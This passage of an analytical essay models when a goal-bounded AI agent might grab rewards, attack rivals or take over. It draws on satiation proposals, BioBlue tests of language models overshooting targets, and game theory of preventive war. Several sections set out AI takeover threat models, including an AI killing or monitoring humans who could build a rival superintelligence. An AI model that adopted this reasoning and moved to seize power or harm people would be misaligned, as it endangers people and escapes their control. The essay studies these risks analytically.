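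This condition helps to explain the proposal's warning about AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. If an AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the developers will keep providing the reward, it needs an 89 per cent chance of success before a takeover looks worthwhile. A weak AI's chance is far lower. A far stronger AI may be almost certain of success, so a modest doubt about the developers is enough to make taking the reward safer than waiting for it. The reward is no harder for the developers to provide, but the AI can now get it without trusting them.

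Maintenance goals are harder to satiate than wants that end with each task. An AI that wants developers to keep a permanent copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, has to trust them for as long as it cares about the copy. If the company has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of failing or changing its mind, the chance that it stores the copy for a full century is only 61 per cent. According to the proposal, developers also can't honestly measure the strength of this want with repeated small offers, because they either store the weights or they don't.

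Satiation can also make things worse. If an AI mostly wants rewards but has a small ambition for long-term power, satisfying its wish for rewards gives the ambition more influence over its behaviour. To satiate an AI, developers must first learn what it wants. When asked what it wanted in the proposal's test, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

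### Testing language models on bounded goals

All this assumes that an AI can keep to a limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple numerical tasks. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

In the simplest maintenance task, each of the two models had to keep a bodily level near a target by choosing how much to eat. The level also changed randomly by between −5 and +3 at every step. Each unit of food earned one point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models largely succeeded.

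When they had two independent levels to maintain, both models drove one far past its target in some runs. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept feeding one level until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, its helpings grew to 325 units and the level finished 10,978 above the target. The scoring rule deducts about 110,000 points a step for an excess that large and awards only 325 for a helping of 325, so the model wasn't exploiting a flaw in its rewards. It could reduce an excess only by not eating and waiting for the level to fall. In a third run it did wait while an excess fell from 48 to 31, but then it started eating five units a step and ended 131 above the target.

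In another task, the models had to build up two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run at 125 and 1,105. The models erred in both directions when they had to harvest a food supply that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini often let the supply reach its maximum and then took too little.

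Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, write that once the models flip into this behaviour, "they usually do not recover". They publish logs of individual runs but no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions and lose track of the original instructions. It does not explain why this happens only when there are several objectives. If copying is the cause, the failure has little to do with Armstrong's argument, in which an agent drops its limit because a maximiser would also meet the target. The models in *BioBlue* answered only with numbers and could not build a successor. They also had no rivals, since only random changes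 disturbed the levels, and overeating did not make them safer.

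## Why a distant rival that grows differs from a natural danger

The language models in *BioBlue* had to cope only with random changes, which, like rust, don't get better at beating a defence. A garage that keeps out this year's rain will keep out the next century's rain if the agent maintains it. But a person who wants the car to be blue can save up for better tools, learn how the garage works and look for a window that doesn't lock.

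Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions run by AI could last for millions of years, finds most natural dangers manageable. It cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation for good this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the Sun for years, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for the dust to settle. An agent can take such precautions once and then maintain them. Disease is also a natural danger, but germs multiply and evolve around defences. Forethought thinks AIs could make a digital equivalent very improbable by copying themselves almost without error, which would leave little variation for evolution to act on. So the important difference is whether a danger can grow or adapt, and a rival can do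 both.

### Attacks of many kinds

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and regulation, compared two kinds of defence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A tortoise's shell reduces bites and blows of every sort to almost nothing while the tortoise sits still. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and answer each thrust with the right parry. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the fencer's kind of defence, and he proves it with a game. A table has a row for each attack and a column for each reply. The attacker picks a row, the defender sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that no reply gives the same result against two different attacks. Then a defender with c replies to r attacks cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below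 r/c. If we measure variety by logarithms, this becomes

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of attacks − variety of replies.

Under this condition, "the car is red" can appear only once in each column, so a guard with eight replies can answer at most eight attacks. If there are nine possible attacks and the weather brings one at random, the car stays red at most eight times out of nine. A vandal who has studied the garage always picks an attack the guard can't answer. If the vandal then invents a tenth attack, the guard needs two new replies to be safe.

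But the condition often fails. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn subtract a further term for buffering, which is passive protection such as a tortoise's shell. They reject the popular version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it still finds food and avoids many different poisons. Similarly, a steel door stops paint of every colour. An agent therefore needs new responses only to attacks that get past its passive protection. It could also reduce the variety of attacks by getting rid of the attacker, but whether that would be worthwhile is a separate question.

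### A fixed holding against a growing rival

A large enough rival may not need a clever attack. Suppose a bounded agent holds 100 units of resources and never adds to them. An attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win, so the defence advantage is 10. A rival starts with 1 unit and grows continuously at 2 per cent a year, which gives it exp(0.02t) units after t years. (All these numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the rival can use everything it has against the agent.) The defence fails when the rival reaches 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, at

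t = ln(1000)/0.02 ≈ 345 years.

Unlike a constant hazard, this danger changes as the rival grows. In year 300 the rival has about 403 units and still can't win, but 45 years later it can. An agent that judged the danger in year 300 by its past record would have three centuries of reassuring evidence.

Doubling the agent's holdings to 200 units delays the failure by ln(2)/0.02, or about 35 years, and every further doubling adds another 35. Even holding a million units would delay it by only about 460 years. If the agent instead grows at 1 per cent a year, it lasts 691 years. Against a rival that never stops growing at 2 per cent, it is permanently safe only if its own growth eventually matches that rate. It can start later and remain smaller than the rival. For example, it could wait until the rival has 500 units, in year 311, and then grow at the same rate, which would keep it at a fifth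 of the rival's size when a tenth is enough. This works only if there are still resources left to take, and the rival may find it hard to tell such growth from expansionism.

If the rival levels off at 500 units, the defence never fails. If a rival's ceiling is C units and the agent has a defence advantage of k, the agent needs slightly more than C/k units to be safe. With a ceiling of 5,000 and k = 10, it would need a little over 500 units and could then stop acquiring more. The third premise of the argument from defence, that more power keeps lowering the risk however much the agent already has, is therefore true of only some rivals.

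No rival can grow exponentially for ever. After 10,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, its resources would have multiplied by about 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A civilisation that spreads through space at a fixed speed controls a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so its resources double only when its age has increased by 26 per cent. Against such a rival, doubling the agent's holdings extends a defence that lasts a million years to 1.26 million. That gain is far larger than the 35 years that doubling adds against a rival growing at 2 per cent a year, but it still doesn't make the agent permanently safe.

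The agent may not know where the rival's ceiling is. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that the ceiling is above 1,000 units and a 1 per cent chance that it is above 10,000. With 100 units the agent has a 90 per cent chance of lasting safety, and with 1,000 units it has a 99 per cent chance. An agent that settles for 95 per cent would stop somewhere between 100 and 1,000 units. One that maximises its safety would keep adding units as long as it thought a higher ceiling was possible. If the agent discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, however, a loss in year 345 has about a thirty-millionth of the weight of a loss today, so it has almost no reason to do anything about the rival.

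The defence advantage can also change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay on how present choices could determine the long-term future, points out that castles and trench warfare favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. If a new weapon cut the advantage from 10 to 1 in year 240 of the model, the defence would fail at once, because the rival would already have 122 units. The essay suggests that such surprises would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people or machines have invented every major technology. An agent would then no longer need a reserve against unknown weapons. Before then, it has a reason to hold more than C/k but can't easily work out how much more.

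### Alien civilisations

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes the most distant rivals in the debate, aliens who might arrive after millions of years. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when humanity's descendants might meet some. They model "grabby" civilisations, which by definition expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and disappear only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. Such civilisations begin only in regions that no other has reached. They become more common with time because evolution must complete several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce one. The chance of completing n hard steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ, and for large regions of space Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate.

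The evidence for these civilisations is indirect. On most of the assumptions Hanson and colleagues consider, humanity has appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. Grabby civilisations would explain this, since anyone who evolved much later would find the universe already full. Hanson and colleagues fit their model to the date of humanity's appearance and to the absence of visible alien civilisations. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one roughly 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

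The empty sky is also evidence about how early an agent could see a rival. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, some should look large in our sky. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. The light from such a civilisation then arrives only a little ahead of its ships. If it starts a billion light years away, the gap is about 110 million years at 90 per cent of light speed and about 10 million at 99 per cent, ignoring the expansion of the universe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion may not be visible at all. It cites an infrared survey that found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by a civilisation giving off large amounts of waste heat, as evidence that loud civilisations of that size are rare or absent. Quiet ones could have escaped the survey. If expansion is quiet,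 an agent might get no early warning, but Hanson and colleagues' inference about speed would also be weaker.

Distance also delays the response. An agent sees a rival 100 light years away as it was a century ago, and anything it sends takes at least another century to get there. By then, a rival growing at 2 per cent a year would be more than 50 times larger than it looked. A rival ten light years away would be only about 50 per cent larger. Waiting for a distant rival to look dangerous is therefore risky, but this is a better argument for building defences at home than for sending an attack.

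### Attack and defence between the stars

Rob Wiblin (2026), in a talk on war in space for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have every technology that known physics allows. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but if the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, the attacker's information about its target would be 5 million years out of date by then. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random.

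A projectile can steer towards its target as it approaches, but it is slower than light. At 90 per cent of light speed, it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which Wiblin rounds down to 250,000. The defender only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. The warning time is proportional to the distance, so the same projectile fired from four light years away would give only about five months. Invasion ships would do worst, since they would have to brake for thousands of years with their exhaust visible to the defenders.

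Wiblin concludes that a prepared galaxy is extremely hard to conquer and that whoever settles one first will probably keep it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes a similar suggestion about star systems. But the defender in Wiblin's comparison is as large as the attacker and has spread billions of mobile habitats across its galaxy. A bounded agent with one car on one planet looks more like present-day humanity, which Wiblin describes as maximally vulnerable. By his figures, a laser drawing on a whole galaxy would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The agent could hide its car or put it on a ship that keeps changing course, but it can't spread one car across a galaxy. An attacker that only wants to destroy something also doesn't have to conquer and hold territory.

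How much of the universe the agent needs for its defence therefore depends heavily on the defence advantage. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and stop growing when it runs into its neighbours. They assume that borders stay where they meet, so the model isn't evidence that defence wins. If a rival could attack with 10 million galaxies, an agent with a defence advantage of 10 would need a million galaxies to keep one car red. With an advantage of 10 million, it would need one galaxy. Wiblin's arguments make a large advantage plausible over such distances, because a rival could hardly concentrate all its strength on one place, but they don't show how large.

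### Preparing for a rival that may not exist

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, thinks humanity should prepare for alien AIs although nobody has found evidence of alien civilisations. He quotes Miller and Felton's argument that even a peaceful species with no wish to leave its solar system should recognise that evolution could produce an imperialistic species elsewhere. The peaceful species might then colonise its neighbourhood as prudent self-defence. Naudé adds that humanity should develop AI faster and keep its economy growing, so that it doesn't fall too far behind a possible rival.

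He also reports reasons for restraint. Baum and colleagues warn that a civilisation that appears to be expanding rapidly might provoke a preemptive strike, so precautions against an imagined enemy could create a real one. Dutil and Dumas suggest that growth collapses in most civilisations before they can leave their planets, in which case most possible rivals would never grow very large. Gale and colleagues think that artificial superintelligences might prefer to cooperate with one another or keep apart. Ord covers many dangers in his book on existential risks but dismisses alien AI in a paragraph.

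Whether an agent has reason to act against distant rivals depends partly on how long its goal has to last. If the car has to stay red for a million years, a meeting that is at least 200 million years away gives the agent no reason to prepare. Wiblin also thinks aliens are unlikely to find and destroy the Earth in the next 1,000 years, since none have done so in the past billion. If the car has to stay red as long as possible, the agent eventually has to take aliens seriously, but a delay of 1,000 years leaves it plenty of time to build defences. Its better reason to hurry is that someone else may take the resources. If first settlers usually keep what they settle, and the agent leaves the neighbouring galaxies empty, a rival that it can't remove may settle them. This reason is weaker if defenders have such a large advantage that the agent can manage without those galaxies.

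### People who could build a rival

Humanity is no match for a superintelligence, so in the terms of the growth model it looks like a rival with a very low ceiling. But people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which is the worry in the online supplement. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that taking humans apart for materials would probably be easier for the first AI than either protecting all its infrastructure against the second or monitoring people who were trying to evade it. A second superintelligence might grow very fast. If it doubled its resources every month instead of growing at 2 per cent a year, it would go from 1 unit to about 1,000 in ten months, and the first AI would have to notice it almost immediately.

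Several people replied that guarding against humans would take very few resources. One commenter estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on this and face much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another says that running several superintelligent police AIs for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. *AGI and Lock-in* reaches a similar conclusion about an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its loyal AIs could far outnumber everyone else and watch any potential rival as closely as necessary. They might have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power, and from settling parts of space outside the institution's control.

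These replies don't refute Soares, who has in mind an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI will choose whichever option uses fewer resources, even if the difference is only a trillionth of what it has. But even a slight concern for humans would outweigh so small a saving, and so might the prospect of learning from them or some worry about how other powerful beings would react to their destruction. Soares's argument is stronger for a weak AI, because monitoring everyone would take a lot of its resources or be impossible. The first commenter accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. However, people also have the best chance of defeating an AI while it is weak, so an attack would be a serious gamble.

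Monitoring will probably miss something occasionally. Even a one in a million chance each year that someone builds a rival undetected adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a million years, unless the agent keeps improving while the people it watches do not. Monitoring of this kind limits how much the rival can grow.

If an agent had to act against anything that could produce a threat, it would have to act against almost everything. Microbes on another planet might evolve into an expansionist civilisation in a few billion years. The robots guarding the garage might change their goals, and so might a colony the agent founded for its own protection, which would then be a rival with a large head start. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends regularly returning AIs to a tested state and having other AIs supervise them, and says it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate these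 changes in goals. Until the agent has done so, growing for safety can also create new rivals.

The agent therefore has to consider how likely each source is to produce a rival, how soon, how large the rival could become and how easily the agent could stop it in time. A laboratory close to building a second superintelligence would rank near the top, and most people would rank far below it. Soares might answer that the survivors could build another laboratory, but that would take time and a great deal of equipment, and the agent could watch for the attempt.

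## When striking early is better than defence, deterrence or agreement

An agent that finds a dangerous rival has a reason to respond. It could lock the garage, watch the rival, threaten to retaliate or offer a deal. It could also attack, but it may lose the car if the attack fails, so it needs a stronger reason to attack than to use the other options.

### How likely a strike has to be to succeed

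Let r be the hazard that the rival adds, b the hazard from everything else and ρ the discount rate. If the agent leaves the rival alone, the car is worth v/(ρ + b + r), as for any constant hazard. Suppose that a strike works with probability q and removes the rival for good, and that a failed strike loses the car at once. The strike is then worth qv/(ρ + b), ignoring what it costs to carry out. It pays only if

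q > (ρ + b)/(ρ + b + r).

With b and r both at 0.001 a year and no discounting, a strike must be more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. If a better lock cuts the rival's hazard to 0.0001, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. (The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Goal | Threshold when r = 0.001 | Threshold when r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Red as long as possible | 50% | 91% |
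| The same, with a 5% yearly discount | 98% | 99.8% |
| Red for 10 years | 99% | 99.9% |
| Red for 1,000 years | 37% | 90% |
| Red as long as possible, with no other hazard | 0% | 0% |

If the car has to last until a fixed date T, the threshold is exp(−rT). Other hazards don't affect this threshold because they reduce the car's chances by the same proportion whether or not the agent strikes. An agent that only cares about the next ten years therefore has almost no reason to strike, however dangerous the rest of the world is.

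These figures are higher if the agent must give something up to strike. If it gives up something it values as much as 200 years of a red car, the 50 per cent threshold becomes 70 per cent. Concern for the people it would harm also raises the threshold. A successful strike may also frighten others into becoming enemies. If they add a new hazard of 0.0005 a year, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and if they add 0.001, even a strike that is certain to succeed gains nothing. An agent that settles for a 95 per cent chance cannot count a strike with lower odds as safe enough.

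In the last row of the table, an agent with no discounting and no other hazard should accept any chance of success, even one in a million. Leaving the rival alone gives the car an expected 1,000 years, while success would make the expected duration infinite, and a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Arguments that a patient agent would attack at almost any odds depend on something close to this limit, which is doubtful because the hazard b is never exactly zero. The agent could make mistakes, its own goals could change, or another rival could appear. The threshold is about one in a million if b is one in a billion a year, and about one in a thousand if b is one in a million. The agent would be risking its car on an estimate of b, which nobody could measure.

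The limit also assumes that the rival's hazard stays at 0.001 forever. An agent that had somehow removed every other danger could presumably keep improving its defences against this one. If the hazard falls fast enough, the car has some chance of lasting forever without a strike. Its expected duration is then infinite whether or not the agent attacks, so the formula gives no reason to prefer attacking.

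### What waiting costs

An agent can put off deciding whether to strike. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of success and doesn't discount the future. Striking now gives the car an expected 800 years, compared with 500 if the agent never strikes. If the chance will still be 80 per cent next year, waiting until then reduces the expected duration by only about seven months and gives the agent a year to learn more, build defences or negotiate.

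But if the rival is growing and the chance that a strike succeeds will drop to 70 per cent by next year, waiting loses about 100 expected years. So the pressure to strike early comes mostly from expecting that a strike will soon become harder. A rival that is dangerous but stable gives the agent little reason to hurry. Expecting a strike to become harder also makes it difficult for the two sides to agree on an alternative.

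### Why a rising rival's promise may not be enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states that understand this still sometimes fight. One reason is that they hide how strong or determined they are. Another is a commitment problem. Even if the two sides know everything about each other, one may be unable to make a binding promise not to exploit greater strength later.

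*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition under which this leads to war. Suppose an older agent and a rival share an income of 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of those units and give the rest to the winner. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Powell's.) The rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning today, so the older agent can expect 70 per cent of 80 units, or 56 a year, from fighting now, and the rival can expect 24. Both would do better with a permanent 60 to 40 split.

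Now suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise to 70 per cent next year. It will then expect 56 units a year from fighting, so it will no longer accept 40. From then on, the older agent can get at most 44 a year, less than the 56 a year it can expect from fighting now. The rival could offer it all 100 units this year, but that is enough only if the older agent values next year less than 79 per cent as much as this year. A more patient agent will fight, even though both sides know of a deal that would leave them better off.

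If the rival's chance rises only to 50 per cent, it can expect 40 units from fighting. The older agent can then keep up to 60 and has no reason to start a war. For very patient sides, Powell's condition for war is that

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. With d at 20 per cent, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points. So growth alone isn't enough to make war rational. The shift in power has to be large compared with the cost of fighting.

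In this argument, the declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack. According to Fearon, it fights "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Fearon and Powell assume that each side wants as large a share as possible, but a bounded agent does not. If the agent with the red car needs only 10 units a year, the 44 it gets in the later peace give it everything it wants. It would be foolish to give that up for a 70 per cent chance of 80 units. Even a rival that was certain to win would do better to leave the agent its 10 units if taking them meant a fight that destroyed 20.

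A satiable goal therefore removes much, but not all, of the motive for preventive war. The agent still has reason to worry if the rival wants the car itself, or if the rival will become so strong that it would lose fewer than 10 units by taking the last 10. A superintelligence facing humans might well be in that position.

Powell shows that a deal is possible even over the car itself, which can't be both red and blue. If a war would leave the car red with probability 0.6, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of a war. The problem is again commitment, since the loser may refuse to hand over the car.

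### The advantage of shooting first

Even two equally strong sides can have a commitment problem if attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Meeting every day doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the one who broke the promise.

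Suppose side A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if the other side does. If the prize is worth 1 and the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 0.3, any division of the prize leaves at least one side better off attacking. If defenders have the advantage, both sides will keep to a wider range of divisions. Fearon also considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring whoever strikes first. These can make war less attractive to a state that cares mainly about survival, and presumably to an agent with a maintenance goal too.

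Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme beliefs about that advantage, yet they had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He considers preventive war, fought to stop a rival from growing stronger, more common, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. The German chancellor Bismarck had come to think that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death." A generation later, in 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders willing to risk a general war, but even then they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

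### Armed peace and the shadow of the future

A war can also look attractive when deterring a rival is expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the United States might have to pay to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, and wrote that this could force it to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell quotes the letter to illustrate a commitment problem that can arise even when neither side is growing stronger. In his model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if deterring each other takes a larger share of their joint resources than war would destroy.

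McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, develop this idea with a model of two identical sides that compete for a prize Y every period. The sides can agree on how to divide the prize, but they can't make binding agreements to disarm, so they spend eA and eB on arms each period. A conflict destroys part of that period's prize and permanently eliminates the loser. The winner then gets the whole prize every period and spends nothing on arms.

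Let p be the probability that there will be another period, and D the value that a conflict destroys. The sides prefer conflict if p is greater than

p* = D/(eA + eB + D).

Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms in each period, and a conflict destroys 30. Fighting loses 30 now but saves the two sides' combined arms spending of 60 in every later period. If p is the chance that each period is followed by another, the expected number of later periods is p/(1 − p), so fighting is better on average when p is above one third. A higher p favours fighting because the savings are expected to last longer.

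The effect can be stronger when the sides choose how much to spend on arms. The future prize is then worth more to the winner, so each side spends more, which makes peace even more expensive. In one example from McBride and Skaperdas, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending.

This differs from a familiar result about repeated games, which depends on a cheated player still being there to punish the cheater. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If they expect to meet many times, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then refuse to cooperate again. The more they care about the future, the more this threat deters cheating. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser of a conflict disappears and can't punish anyone.

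In the 2009 version of their paper, McBride and Skaperdas allow that peaceful disarmament might also be stable in such a setting. Both outcomes would then be stable for at least some values of p, and we couldn't tell from the model which one the players will choose. McBride and Skaperdas also expect that the more the players care about the future, the more worthwhile it is to build courts and other institutions that enforce agreements. Caring about the future therefore makes an agent want a lasting solution, which could be war, disarmament or an enforceable agreement.

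The result also depends heavily on how much the winner must spend on arms after victory. Suppose it must keep spending 30 per period because other rivals remain. Fighting then saves only 30 in each later period, and p has to be above one half for fighting to be better than settlement. If the winner must spend 60, fighting saves nothing and settlement is always better. An agent that expects new rivals to replace the old one should therefore be much less willing to strike than one that expects to face no other rival.

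### Laboratory tests of the long shadow

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the same numbers: a prize of 100 points, 30 points each for arms and 30 points lost in a conflict. Each player chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each received 20 points per round. If at least one chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in any later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and then received nothing. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew in advance.

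| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points after a flip | Players who chose to flip | Pairs in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Each percentage of players who flipped is based on 384 choices. Because one player was enough to start a conflict, conflict occurred in about half of the pairs in the one-round game, and in 87 and 92 per cent of pairs in the two longer games. Flips were more common in the longer games than in the one-round game in all three sessions, and 54 per cent of players flipped more often in both longer games. The difference between the two longer games is less reliable. When the chance of another round rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of flips rose from 51 to 73 per cent in one session but fell slightly in the other two.

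The experiment shows that many people will give up something now for a lasting advantage when doing so raises their expected points. It is weaker evidence about whether they would attack someone. The instructions used neutral words, and the players couldn't negotiate, disarm or build defences. The winner also took the loser's share of the prize, so the choices don't show whether players wanted safety or gain. About a third of the choices at 0.75 were still to split, although flipping nearly doubled the expected points.

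*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested Fearon's model, in which one side knows its bargaining position will get worse. Players bargained over a resource, and a rejected offer led to a costly lottery for all of it. Here too, a higher chance of further rounds led to more breakdowns, particularly once players had experience of the game. Two different commitment problems produced the same pattern, though the experimenters had designed both games so that a longer future favoured conflict.

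### Defences, retaliation and watching

Hardening the garage is often the simplest alternative to a strike, because it doesn't require the rival's consent and the agent doesn't lose the car if an attempt to improve the lock fails. In the threshold model, hardening raises the chance of success required for a strike from 50 to 91 per cent. But the agent has to keep spending resources on it, and a fixed defence may eventually fail against a rival that keeps growing.

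Deterrence works by ensuring that an attack would harm the attacker even if it succeeds, so the defender needs forces that can survive the attack. Suppose the rival has 14 hidden bases, any one of which could destroy the car in retaliation, and the agent has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the agent finds all 14 only 49 per cent of the time, just below a 50 per cent threshold for striking. Repeated play doesn't help in McBride and Skaperdas's model because the model assumes that the victim of a surprise attack can't punish it, an assumption that fails when the victim has surviving forces.

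An agent that cares only about keeping one car red may find it hard to deter rivals by threatening retaliation. Once a vandal has permanently painted the car blue, the agent gains nothing by retaliating, and a rival that knows this will not believe the threat. The agent would need to make retaliation automatic or have something left to protect. For example, if every red day counts and the agent can repaint the car, it has a reason to stop the vandal from coming back. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents or stop a rival that becomes able to destroy all the agent's forces at once.

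Monitoring is most useful when the agent doesn't know how dangerous the rival is. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that it adds a hazard of 0.01 a year. With other hazards at 0.001 a year, the car would last an expected 1,000 years beside a harmless rival and 91 years beside a dangerous one, a weighted average of 909 years. A strike would therefore have to be more than 91 per cent likely to succeed. The simple formula again gives a threshold of 50 per cent, which is too low because it uses the rival's average hazard of 0.001 instead of averaging the expected lifetimes.

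If the agent could find out quickly and with little effort which kind of rival it faced, and then had an 80 per cent chance of removing a dangerous one, the expected duration would rise to 980 years. Striking immediately with the same 80 per cent chance would give only 800 years. Monitoring is much less useful if the dangerous kind of rival can hide until it is too strong to attack.

### Trade with a rival that one could rob

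In the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an agent trades and cooperates only as long as it gains more that way than by taking the resources by force or other means. This limits how far trade can keep powerful agents peaceful, as some writers expect it to because a living partner can keep providing things that a dead one can't.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent always picks the best available strategy. The mathematics covers a single agent that knows how the world will respond, so it can't be used to estimate how often force is the better option. In the real world, other agents can resist, remember and warn each other, which may make taking things by force much less worthwhile than it looks.

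In the threshold model, trade can remove an agent's reason to strike. Suppose an agent has a red car, and its rival adds a hazard of 0.0003 a year but also supplies a rustproof coating that cuts the other hazards from 0.001 to 0.0005. The total hazard with the rival is 0.0008, so the car lasts an expected 1,250 years. Without the rival it lasts 1,000 years, so even a strike that was certain to succeed would be a mistake. If the agent learned to make the coating itself, the total hazard would be 0.0008 with the rival and 0.0005 without it, and a strike with a better than 63 per cent chance of success would increase the car's expected life. A weaker party that relies on trade for its safety therefore has to remain useful, because the stronger party may learn to make what it supplies.

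Trade can also make a rival stronger. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising power that can open its market completely or keep some barriers. War with the declining power, which can mean a trade war, would freeze the barriers in place. If the rising power keeps its barriers for now, the declining power can either fight over a small market or stay at peace and share a larger one later. Keeping the barriers can therefore prevent a war, provided that they reduce the market's value enough and that the rising power itself prefers this poorer peace. The rising power doesn't have to promise anything about its future behaviour, because the barriers already make fighting now less profitable. Liu and Wen mention other solutions to the commitment problem, including low-level conflict that slows the rival's rise and capital markets open to both sides.

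### Agreements that outlast a shift in power

Fearon suggests that a rising side could avoid a preventive attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. States in the old European balance of power sometimes did this by allowing each other "compensation", usually territory, to match their own gains. A transfer of power is more reliable than a promise because it limits what the rising side will be able to do.

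The problem also arises in the debate about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries might attack because they believed AI would give the United States that kind of dominance. Patell and Guest don't assume that AI will make it possible, and note that preventing retaliation would be technically very demanding.

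Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty or promise that restrains a country today may have little effect once that country is far stronger. A sum of money that is enormous now, for example, could be trivial after rapid economic growth. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, either because new people take charge or because the same people want different things once they have the power to get them. An honest promise can fail for either reason. An agent might believe that its neighbour has no interest in blue paint today and still worry about what the neighbour will want, and be able to do, in 50 years.

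Spending a lot of money on looking peaceful does not show that a country is restrained. An aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it grows, so it will spend the same amount and break its word later. Patell and Guest get a better result from a penalty that applies only if the country breaks its commitment. In their model, even an aggressive country keeps its word if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominating others, so nobody has to find out which kind of country it is. However, the gain from dominance could be far larger than the damage to its reputation.

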